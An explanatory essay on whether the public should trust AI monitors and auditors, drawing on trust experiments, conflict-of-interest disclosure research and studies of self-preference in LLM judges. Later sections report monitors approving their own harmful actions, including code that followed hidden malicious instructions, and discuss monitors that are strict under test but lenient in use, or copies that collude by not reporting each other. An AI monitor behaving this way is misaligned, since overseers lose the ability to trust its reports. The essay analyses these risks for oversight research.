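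ChatGPT was a player in these games and did not audit or monitor anyone, but the contrast with the bank experiment is still informative. There the AI stood between executives and their bonuses, while here it played for someone who could profit at the participant's expense. People might well trust a machine that restrains a self-interested person and distrust one that represents him, which would explain both sets of results. But in some games ChatGPT followed the other player's own preferences, including whether he favoured selfishness or altruism, and participants treated it no differently. If they had been thinking mainly about the person behind the machine, his preferences should have mattered. However, they also doubted that ChatGPT represented him adequately, which could explain why his preferences made no difference.

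### The motives of the maker

Someone who is certain that an AI has no motives can still suspect the company that built it. Nyilasy and colleagues raise the possibility that if people believed employees were using a company's AI for their own ends, they might attribute the employees' motives to the AI. None of the five experiments tested this.

Distrust of people can therefore either raise or lower acceptance of an AI monitor. A bank customer who thinks the staff are careless may welcome a monitor because it replaces them, while a customer who thinks the management is greedy may distrust the same monitor because the management wrote its rules. A survey that measured only how much people distrust banks could miss both effects, since they would partly cancel out.

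There is some evidence that trust in a company transfers to its AI. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) cites a study by Frank and Otterbring (2023) in which people who trusted a company more were also more willing to adopt its AI services. The 2023 study didn't explain why people trusted the company, which Prissé and colleagues set out to discover.

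Prissé and colleagues asked 600 people in Singapore to grade short descriptions of unnamed AI companies. Each description covered five features, each with three possible versions. Participants graded 40 companies, the first 13 as practice. A company with what the researchers had defined as the least attractive version of every feature had a baseline grade of about 2.87. The table shows how much each improvement added to that grade.

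| Feature | Middle version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | explains its AI selectively: +0.87 | explains it fully: +1.82 |
| **Benevolence** | considers the benefits for society but ignores feedback: +0.69 | considers the benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
| **Standards** | follows national standards instead of its own: +0.47 | follows international standards: +0.62 |
| **Data** | trains its AI on a large public dataset: +0.43 | trains it on a small dataset made for the task: +0.02 |
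| **Reliability** | its AI copes with some complex environments: +0.12 | its AI copes with many: +0.14 |

Adding these up gives a grade of about 6.2 for a company that explains everything and listens to its customers, but follows its own rules and sells basic technology. A company with international standards and the most capable technology would get only about 3.6 if it explained nothing and ignored feedback. The sums leave out some smaller effects of particular combinations. For example, benevolence added more to the grade when the company also explained its technology fully. Prissé and colleagues think people believe a company's account of itself when its actions support that account.

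The low figure for reliability does not show that people would tolerate an unreliable monitor, because even the least reliable technology in the experiment did its job in ordinary conditions. Nobody graded a company whose product failed, such as a monitor that misses one dangerous action in six.

"Benevolence" also had a looser meaning here than in Mayer and colleagues' model, since a company can listen to its customers in order to sell more products. Participants may have rewarded responsiveness without forming any view of the company's motives. They also had to take each description as fact, whereas real customers can doubt such claims when they read them in advertisements.

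The companies in Prissé and colleagues' study made AI, but their descriptions didn't mention overseers. If the results also apply to a company that makes an AI monitor, publishing the monitor's rules should help more than modestly improving its performance. That should hold even though few customers would read the rules, because participants rewarded companies for explaining their technology when the descriptions didn't promise that anyone would understand the explanation.

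### Can an AI show integrity?

A developer could also try to address suspicion by having the AI tell people about its principles and limits. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) tested this with 160 people who estimated the calories in photographed meals. For each meal, participants chose whether to rely on their own judgement or on an AI agent's.

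The agent gave different groups different kinds of explanation. In one, it was honest about what it could do and how confident it was. In another, it was open about how it had reached its estimate. In a third, which Mehrotra and colleagues link to fairness, it pointed out possible biases in its data or methods.

Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when it matched how well the agent actually performed. Participants who read about possible biases achieved this more often than those who read the other explanations. But feelings of trust grew more, and recovered better, when the agent was honest about its abilities and confidence. So a company that wanted its AI overseer to be popular might choose a different explanation from a regulator that wanted the public to judge it accurately.

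The agent estimated the calories in a meal for its user rather than checking another system, and a bad estimate does little harm. The experiment also tested only the display of integrity. The honest explanations were part of the agent's design, and a dishonest company could write equally modest ones. An explanation from a company's monitor may not reassure a customer who doubts the company, because the company controls the explanation.

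Still, an AI monitor could usefully disclose its particular weaknesses. When the bank's monitor blocks the payment to the builder, it could tell the customer that it sometimes misjudges which accounts people mean. She would know to look for that kind of mistake and have less reason to see a wrong block as a trick by the bank.

### When the AI is watching another AI

Applying these findings to AI overseers is a matter of inference.

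The best argument for applying them is that people are suspicious of whoever does the checking. A bonus gave the human checker at the bank a reason to overlook violations, and it would have done so whether employees or software committed them. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a similar reason to overlook a fault in its newest model, so people might prefer an AI auditor.

The argument weakens if people don't picture anyone like that engineer. An AI agent that takes money from the wrong account gains nothing from it, and most people would probably think it had made a mistake rather than given in to temptation. The customer then needs a competent overseer more than an incorruptible one, and the contrast with a greedy human disappears.

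Without that contrast, people seem to favour the human. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, respondents chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers that performed equally well on average. They were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human in a crime scenario and 4.3 points more likely in a loan scenario. The decisions affected people, so the human's advantage might be smaller if they affected an AI agent. But nothing in these results suggests that people would prefer an AI overseer to an ordinary salaried employee.

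People may also suspect two AI systems of siding with each other, as they sometimes suspect police officers of protecting one another. They would have to believe that an AI can be loyal to its own kind, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that it has no motives. However, people hold both ideas about machines, and news of a swarm of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face may have made the idea of loyalty more vivid. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) gives indirect support, reporting that members of groups protected by discrimination law reacted more negatively to an algorithm that they saw as sorting people into social groups the way humans do. So people can credit an algorithm with a human habit of thinking in groups, but this does not show that they would also think it belongs to a group and favours the other members.

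A more sophisticated customer could have the same worry without believing that AI systems are loyal to each other. If the agent and the monitor are copies of one model, they may misread a message in the same way, and the monitor would approve the agent's mistake. She might describe this as the two systems siding with each other, although her objection is about the monitor's ability to catch errors. Using a monitor built on a different model might answer that objection, but proof that the monitor had no stake in the outcome would not.

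Suspicion of a shared maker seems more likely than either of these, because it requires no theory about machines. A company that sells both an agent and its monitor loses money if the monitor makes the agent look dangerous. People already discount a company's audit of itself for much the same reason. In that case the monitor does resemble the executive with a bonus, because its maker has a financial interest in the findings, although the monitor itself has none.

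If this is right, the bank could reduce suspicion by buying the monitor from a company other than the agent's maker. But a monitor from the maker's main competitor would raise the opposite doubt, since the competitor gains whenever the agent looks bad. A customer whose payment was wrongly blocked might suspect that this was the reason.

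## Does trust survive when the overseer's own interests are revealed?

People who suspect that an AI monitor serves its maker usually have little evidence. A news report or a line in the small print could confirm their suspicion, and people who accept AI checkers because they think machines have no motives might then change their minds. Nyilasy and colleagues tested one such revelation in their fourth experiment. As before, the checker monitored a business run by people, not another AI system.

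### A checker with a bad record

The researchers randomly assigned 601 US residents to four groups. Everyone read about an athletic shoe company that tied its executives' pay to its financial performance. The company had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking the ethics of its production. Two groups also read that this checker had previously put financial gains ahead of ethical guidelines. Participants rated their willingness to buy the shoes on a scale from 1 to 7, and later how strongly they suspected the checker of ulterior motives.

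| | AI checker | Human checker |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to buy, nothing bad known | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| Willingness to buy, bad record | 3.49 | 3.19 |
| Fall | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Suspicion, nothing bad known | 2.89 | 3.64 |
| Suspicion, bad record | 4.84 | 5.34 |
| Rise | 1.95 | 1.70 |

The bad record reduced people's willingness to buy almost equally for the AI and the human. For the AI, the drop was about four times as large as the advantage it had gained by being a machine. Willingness to buy was also far lower for an AI with a bad record (3.49) than for a human with no known bad record (4.53). If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had read about the human would be more willing to buy about 69% of the time.

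The AI checker's lead over the human was 0.32 points without the bad record and 0.30 when both had it. Nyilasy and colleagues had predicted that the lead would vanish, reasoning that if people favour the AI because they suspect it less, clear evidence of an ulterior motive on both sides should remove its advantage. They conclude that people have a deep-seated belief that humans are more prone to ulterior motives, and participants did remain less suspicious of the AI even when its record was the same as the human's.

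However, the experiment was too small to show that the revelation affects both checkers equally. With about 150 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two falls is

√((1.23² + 1.55² + 1.38² + 1.59²) / 150) ≈ 0.24

where the four numbers being squared are the groups' standard deviations. The true fall for the AI could therefore be anything from about 0.44 points smaller than the human's to 0.48 points larger. A fall only 0.32 points larger would have wiped out the AI's lead, so the data are compatible with the prediction that seemed to fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the researchers would have needed about 2,500 participants. Even the lead itself is uncertain. It misses the usual 5% threshold both without the bad record (p = 0.069) and with it (p = 0.061), and passes only when the two comparisons are combined (p = 0.013).

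It's also unclear whom the participants blamed. A company that appoints a checker with a history of bending the rules has made a bad choice, whether the checker is a person or a program. If participants were punishing the company for this choice, we would expect the two falls to be about equal, and we could learn little from them about trust in AI. Participants may also have understood "putting profit first" differently, with some imagining an AI that wanted money and others an AI that somebody had set up to favour it.

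### What else could come to light

People might learn other things about an overseer besides a record of favouring profit. A bank customer might learn that the company that makes the bank's AI monitor also sells the bank its payment agent, and so has a financial stake in the monitor's verdicts, though the monitor may never have done anything wrong. She might learn that the monitor favours its own outputs, approving a plan more readily when a copy of the same model wrote it. Or she might learn that it favours AI systems in general, and excuses an agent for something it would report an employee for.

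Nyilasy and colleagues tested only the record of favouring profit. The survey experiment on audits of AI bears on the owner's financial stake, because people there valued a company's audit of itself less than an audit by outsiders. Neither experiment told people about a leaning towards the overseer's own outputs or towards other AI systems. (Whether AI overseers really have such leanings is a separate question from how the public would react to them.)

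Learning that a monitor's maker has a financial stake would probably damage trust less than learning that the monitor favours other AI systems. A bank customer who learned of the stake could still believe that the monitor itself has no motives and direct her distrust at the company that made it, and the bank could respond by changing supplier. Changing supplier would not help if every monitor favoured other AI systems, and that bias would also contradict the belief that machines have no side to take.

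An overseer's bias towards its own outputs is harder to classify. The customer could see it as a fault in the overseer's ability, as with a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high, or as a lack of integrity, as with a biased judge. Research on trust between people suggests that her interpretation would strongly affect whether she trusted the overseer again.

### Faults and betrayals

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why one lapse of integrity usually weighs more than one lapse of ability. People assume that a skilled person can sometimes do badly, perhaps for lack of motivation, but that an unskilled person can't do well. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. With honesty, they assume the opposite, that a dishonest person often behaves honestly, for instance when someone is watching,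 but that an honest person never cheats. One honest act therefore does little to convince them, and they still see someone who has embezzled once as an embezzler even if he steals nothing for years.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a customer thinks that a monitor is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, that an honest monitor never hides a violation, and that a dishonest one hides one in ten. A single hidden violation proves to her that the monitor is dishonest, and no number of honest reports afterwards can change that. Now suppose she wonders instead whether the monitor is skilled, in which case it misses one violation in ten, or unskilled, in which case it misses five. After one miss, the odds are 5 to 1 that it is unskilled. But each violation it then catches multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.9, so after three catches they are

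5 × (0.5 / 0.9)³ ≈ 0.86

to 1, and she should again think it slightly more likely to be skilled than not.

The difference between lapses of ability and lapses of integrity may be smaller for machines. We forgive a skilled person's mistake because people have bad days, but software doesn't get tired. A customer may expect a monitor that misread one message to misread the next one like it, so a single lapse of ability would count for more. A lapse of integrity might count for less, because the maker can retrain or replace the monitor, while an employee who promises to change is still the same person. This is speculation, because Kim and colleagues studied only a human, and nobody in the shoe experiment read about an AI that was merely incompetent.

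### Apology, denial and silence

Kim and colleagues studied how someone can win back trust. They asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of an interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with an accusation from her last job that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Depending on the version, she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough or of understating the gains on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

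An apology generally worked better than a denial when the accusation concerned the job candidate's knowledge, and a denial worked better when it concerned her honesty. This pattern appeared in the students' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. It did not appear in their ratings of her competence or in a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

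Kim and colleagues reason that an apology both admits guilt and promises improvement. People can believe the promise if the problem was a lack of skill, but an admission of dishonesty damages trust more than the promise repairs it. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explains in *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Washington University in St. Louis) that people give the bad act more weight than any later repentance.

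In a second experiment, 444 students also read the ruling of a state accountancy board that had investigated the accusation. When the board found the applicant guilty, students generally trusted her less if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologized. When the accusation concerned honesty, though, a false denial reduced trust almost no more than an apology on most measures, so an applicant who had cheated would have had little reason to confess.

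In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation alone, without evidence, lowered every rating. Comparing the two groups suggests that an apology or a denial restored much of the lost trust, but usually not all of it.

Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi report that organisations lose more trust through moral failures than through poor performance, and that apologies do less to restore trust after moral failures. They add that people find an apology more sincere when it mentions changes in procedure. Fuoli et al. point out that specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended that companies apologise, whereas in experiments on trust between people, denial worked better when someone was accused of deliberate abuse for personal gain.

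Suppose a newspaper reported that a bank's AI monitor had let through hundreds of transfers it should have stopped. If people thought the monitor had misread customers' messages, the bank should probably apologise and explain how it was fixing the problem. If people thought the bank had loosened the rules to earn more fees, an apology would confirm the accusation. The bank might prefer to say nothing. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) compared this response with apology and denial in *Silence Speaks Volumes*. By the reasoning of the 2004 study, silence should do badly in both cases because it neither denies guilt nor promises improvement.

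A false denial is also riskier for the maker of an AI overseer than for an accountant, because outsiders with access to the monitor could test it. They could give the monitor the same transfers again, change only how much the bank stood to earn, and see whether the verdicts changed. Nobody can rerun the accountant's thinking from when she filled in the return.

There is some evidence that trust in AI itself can be repaired. In Mehrotra and colleagues' calorie experiment, honesty about its abilities helped an agent regain trust. But the agent's mistakes were failures of ability, and nobody had accused it of serving someone else's interests.

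### Interests in the small print

Many customers would learn about an overseer's interests from a routine disclosure rather than a scandal. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure.

The history of human auditing shows why regulators wanted auditors to disclose their interests. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, recounts how the auditor Arthur Andersen failed to correct or expose the overstated profits of Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001. By 2000, many accounting firms were earning more from consulting than from auditing. Firms that sold both services to the same client had a reason not to upset that client with an unfavorable audit. US regulators made audit firms reveal how much each client paid them and for what. An AI company that sells a bank both a payment agent and its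 monitor is in a similar position, and a regulator might well require the same disclosure.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it helps to warn people about an adviser's conflict of interest. Estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, and advisers suggested a value to them. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they stood to gain if the estimator guessed too high, and some estimators knew about it.

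Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed to estimators, who did not discount the advice enough. Suppose a jar holds £10. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests £12, and the estimator believes it and is £2 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests £15, and the estimator takes off only £2, guesses £13 and is £3 too high. Disclosure helps only if the listener's correction grows by more than the adviser's exaggeration does.

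*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may strategically raise their figure because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel free to be selfish because they have given fair warning, an effect called moral licensing.

Cain also gives several reasons why listeners correct too little for an adviser's conflict of interest. They would need to know how far the conflict had affected this particular adviser, which is very hard to judge, especially because much of the bias is unconscious. Many people accept that doctors in general respond to such conflicts, but few can imagine it of their own doctor. Numbers also influence people who know the numbers are irrelevant. In one study he describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number,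 treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow advice even as they trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that listeners may feel pressure to comply once they know what the adviser stands to gain, because refusing would openly deny the adviser that benefit. A bank customer is unlikely to feel this pressure from an AI monitor, but she might feel it from an employee who recommended the monitor and mentioned a commission.

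### How far the coin jars apply to AI

The advisers in these experiments were people giving advice, not monitoring anyone, so the findings apply only loosely to an AI monitor, which has no obvious reason to feel morally licensed by a disclosure. But the people who configure the monitor could feel that way. A company that has told customers about its financial stake might worry less about choosing lenient rules. Cain adds that a duty to disclose can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it. An AI company could do this by moving its monitor into a formally separate firm while keeping most of the commercial ties.

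The listeners' behaviour is more relevant, because a bank customer reading a disclosure would also have to work out how much difference the conflict of interest makes. Her task may be harder than theirs. An estimator who doubts a suggestion of £15 can guess £13, but a monitor's decision to let a payment through gives the customer no figure to adjust. She can check the payment herself or stop using the agent, but either way she loses the convenience she wanted. An AI auditor's report that it found no serious problems is just as hard to discount, for the same reason.

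Some researchers reply that disclosure works better outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They agree that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition might also discipline the makers of AI monitors if buyers can tell good monitors from bad ones. Competition would protect the customer less if her bank bought the monitor and preferred a lenient one. Sah and Feiler (2020) describe mixed findings on whether disclosure makes advisers more biased.

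Cain and Banker (2020) respond to the critics in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. They acknowledge that experiments have produced conflicting results, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

Their argument may explain why people reacted so strongly to the shoe company's checker. Participants read that the checker had actually put profit first, so they had little to infer. A customer who reads that a monitor's maker also sells the agent learns only that bias is possible. A routine disclosure would therefore probably cause a smaller fall than the 1.36 points seen here, and the coin experiments suggest that people would often react too little.

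### Losing trust without learning of a motive

Trust in an AI system can also fall when people learn how an institution depends on it, even if nobody mentions the system's own interests. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare claims and decisions about bail. In some descriptions, people did the work. In others, an AI did it or assessed the cases first, and the description listed benefits such as speed and consistency. The rest listed those benefits along with a risk: that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could find out how it reached them.

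After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and decisions that are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
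| AI, benefits and hidden reasoning | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits alone raised trust by half a point, but adding any of the three risks lowered it by about a point, to below the level for human officials. People felt less in control even when they read only about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

The effect on trust varied around these averages. For welfare claims, neither dependence nor the difficulty of challenging decisions clearly lowered trust below that in human officials. That may be because people already trusted the human welfare system less, having read that claims often took four to six weeks.

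The descriptions were also far from neutral. One ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and some mentioned harm that had already happened, such as errors in self-employed people's tax returns that nobody was left to explain. Participants may have been reacting to those failures as well as to the risk. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently to a real system than to an imagined one.

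In this survey, the AI judged citizens' cases and did not oversee other AI systems. The descriptions of decisions that were hard to challenge came closest to AI overseeing AI. In the tax and welfare versions, an AI also carried out the first review of any objection, but the bail version did not mention this. If people had particularly disliked AI review, trust should have fallen least for bail. Compared with human officials, it fell by 0.57 for tax, 0.41 for bail and 0.20 for welfare, which doesn't fit that pattern. However, each figure could be off by about 0.25 in either direction, and the descriptions differed in other ways.

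The survey measured trust in the government, not in the AI, so people transferred their doubts about the system to the institution that used it. A bank could lose trust in the same way through its AI monitor. The bank is particularly at risk of becoming dependent on the monitor if it works well, because there is then less reason to keep the employees who used to review payments. If customers later learned that the monitor favoured its maker, the bank might have nobody left to do the job, and customers would have to keep relying on a monitor they no longer trusted.

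## When is trust in an AI overseer justified?

Many people in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments thought that an AI checker had no self-serving motives. Even if they were right, the checker may not deserve their trust. An overseer deserves trust if it catches what it should and applies its rules evenly. An overseer without self-serving motives may still fail at both, and a bank customer who loses savings as a result is harmed as much as if the failure were deliberate.

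### Do AI judges favour their own work?

A language model acting as a judge shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs higher than they deserve. Research on self-preference applies to AI overseers more directly than any opinion poll does, because it studies AI systems judging the work of AI systems. But most of the judges in this research read short texts, while a monitor has to assess actions.

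In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. The researchers presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order alone changed 25% of GPT-4's choices and 89% of Llama 2's.

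GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. Human readers also preferred GPT-4's summaries, choosing them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred its own much more strongly than they did. The models could often recognise their own summaries. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, self-preference increased along with recognition, which suggested that recognition was the cause.

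There is a duller explanation. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, and so choose its own wrong answer by mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, and measured how often the judge chose its own wrong answer. Then they replaced that answer with a wrong one from a third model and measured again:

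self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

On a set of maths problems, the largest Qwen 2.5 model chose its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34% of the time, so only 20 percentage points of the first figure were self-preference. This comparison rests on just 20 problems. A small Llama model chose its own wrong answers 31% of the time and other models' 36%, so if anything it favoured other models' wrong answers.

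Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. It removed all of it when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary test with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but that result depends on another AI judge, GPT-5, to decide which summaries were better. Self-preference remained more often in the larger models, and today's overseers are more capable than any model in the study.

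The other 90% were still wrong verdicts, so they should not reassure a bank customer much. The remedy depends on why the monitor was wrong. If it favours the agent because both are the same model, the bank can buy a monitor from another company. If the question is simply too hard for the monitor, it will probably be too hard for an equally capable model from another company, so the bank needs a better monitor or an easier question, such as whether the customer named the account.

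Judges also differ widely. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models under-rate their own answers compared with other judges. It proposes a correction that needs no human-labelled examples. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data for the later stages of training. Asking the judge to reason step by step takes fewer resources, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently and made some Qwen models worse.

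Some measured biases in LLM judges are unrelated to who wrote the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several, including preferences for the answer that comes first, for longer answers and for the majority view. An AI auditor that prefers longer answers might be too lenient with an agent that explains itself at length.

### Monitors that have just acted

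In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a monitor's real work. They had ten models rate actions such as changing a program's code or forwarding a company's emails. Sometimes a user presented the action to the model in a new conversation. Other times the action appeared earlier in the same conversation as the model's own previous step.

The models were more lenient towards actions that looked like their own, especially bad ones. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own previous step. In a test of code quality, the chance that a model rated a working piece of code above a broken one fell from 99% to 89%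 when it rated its own work in the same response.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Telling the model outright that it had written the code had little effect, while the position of the action in the conversation mattered much more. This suggests a simple remedy: have the monitor judge every action in a new conversation. Claude Code's monitor already works roughly like this, since it is a separate model that never sees the agent's explanations. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, so the study is not independent support for this design, though it also reports unfavorable results for Claude.

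The bias was strongest when a model rated an action it had actually just taken, and weak or absent when another model or a person had produced the action. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from other sources, so a monitor could pass the test and still be lenient in use, even if no one cheated. Khullar and colleagues also cite evidence that models favour the outputs of similarly built models.

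### A bias is not an interest

A bias is a consistent error in one direction, and a system can have one without having an interest in the result. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high is biased, but it has no interest in the reading because the reading can't benefit or harm it. The findings on self-preference show biases in this sense. Panickssery and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a model has any notion of itself, and they use "self" to mean only that the same model wrote and scored the text.

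A model might have interests as well, depending on what an interest requires. Some philosophers think only beings with feelings can have interests, since nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing. Others think a system that steadily pursues a goal has an interest in whatever serves that goal, whether or not it feels anything. On the second view, training might give a monitor an interest that nobody intended.

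Before a bank trusts a monitor, it needs to know whether the monitor would behave the same way in a test as in use. A scale that reads 20 grams too high does so whether or not it is being tested, so anyone with a known weight can discover the fault and correct for it. But a monitor that pursued a goal strategically could be strict when it detected a test and lenient afterwards. Some safety researchers worry that copies of a model might collude in this way, with one copy declining to report another. Khullar and colleagues doubt that collusion explains their results, but they point out that the consequence is similar, because the monitor is lenient toward its own actions either way.

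People may well be right that today's AI checkers have no motives, and nothing in these studies contradicts that, but they would be wrong to infer that the checkers are neutral.

### The owner's stake

An overseer's owner certainly has interests. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies auditors' terms for how close the owner is to what it examines to audits of algorithms. An audit is first-party if a company audits its own product, second-party if a business customer or someone that customer hires does it, and third-party if an ostensibly independent body does it. A developer that runs an AI auditor on its own models is therefore carrying out a first-party audit, even if the software is impartial.

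The human auditors of algorithms in Raji and colleagues' examples often ran into trouble after they had found a problem. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. An AI auditor can't lose its job for an unwelcome finding, but its owner can still ignore or withhold the finding.

Anthropic's September 2026 index of AI-led research is a recent case of a company measuring itself with its own model. The index estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The scale came from Epoch AI, which Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes as an independent nonprofit.

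According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings.

It is hard to say which way Anthropic's stake might have biased the result. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just called for the industry to slow down, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A low figure would have reassured people who fear that AI will soon build itself. Readers who know about the stake still can't tell whether the true figure is above or below 26%, a difficulty Cain found with disclosures in general.

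An outside team with access could find out by rating a random sample of the index's 378 narrow task categories, either by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and, according to Ghaffary, to give them access comparable to its employees', so they would be well placed to do this.

There is some evidence that outside reviewers notice problems. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing. Most readers of the original report could not have judged the survey for themselves. However, METR was checking an argument rather than an AI overseer, and its objections don't prove the conclusion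 false.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose an AI auditor examines a model and reports no serious faults. How much safer we should then think the model is depends on three numbers: the base rate (the share of models that have a serious fault), the detection rate (the share of faulty models the auditor catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound models it wrongly flags).

Nobody knows these numbers for real audits, so let's invent some. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a serious hidden fault. The auditor catches 90 of the 100 and misses 10. Of the 900 sound models, it wrongly flags 5%, or 45, and clears 855. It therefore issues 865 clean reports, and the share that belong to faulty models is

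10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

The clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 1.2%. The table compares this auditor with a lenient one that misses five times as many faults and a useless one that flags 5% of all models at random.

| AI auditor | Faulty models caught, out of 100 | Clean reports, out of 1,000 | Chance that a cleared model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 865 | 1.2% |
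| Lenient | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| Useless | 5 | 950 | 10% |

The three auditors' clean reports could have identical wording. The lenient auditor also clears more models than the strict one and raises no more false alarms, so a developer that wanted to avoid trouble would prefer it.

The base rate matters as well. If half of all models were faulty, even the strict auditor's clean report would leave a chance of 9.5%. We can avoid guessing the base rate by asking only how far the report should change our minds. A clean report multiplies the odds of a fault by

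(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For the strict auditor, this ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, so a clean report cuts the odds to about a ninth of their previous value. For the useless auditor, it is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so a clean report leaves the odds unchanged.

A developer can also make a good auditor's reports less reliable by running it repeatedly and publishing only the best result. An AI auditor such as Petri holds different conversations each time, so a faulty model may fail one run and pass the next. If the developer runs the strict auditor five times, and the runs succeed or fail independently, a faulty model has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one clean report. Nearly every sound model also gets one, and the chance that a cleared model is faulty rises from 1.2% to about 4.4%. Outsiders therefore need to know how many audits the developer ran as well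 as what the published one found.

### Finding out how often an overseer fails

The detection rate is the hardest number to measure, because nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. Testers can avoid this problem by planting faults, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding study.

Measuring an overseer's miss rate precisely takes many planted faults. The 17% miss rate reported for Claude Code's monitor is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even if an overseer catches all of *n* planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To claim a miss rate below 1%, a company would have to plant about 300 faults and see the overseer catch every one.

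The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest having the agent itself produce the bad actions, under the conditions in which the monitor will later work, instead of importing examples. Testers also plant only the faults they think of. Raji and colleagues recount that for years the US government's regular test of face recognition systems did not measure differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, until an outside audit drew attention to the problem. Those testers were people, but an AI auditor following their instructions would presumably have missed the problem too.

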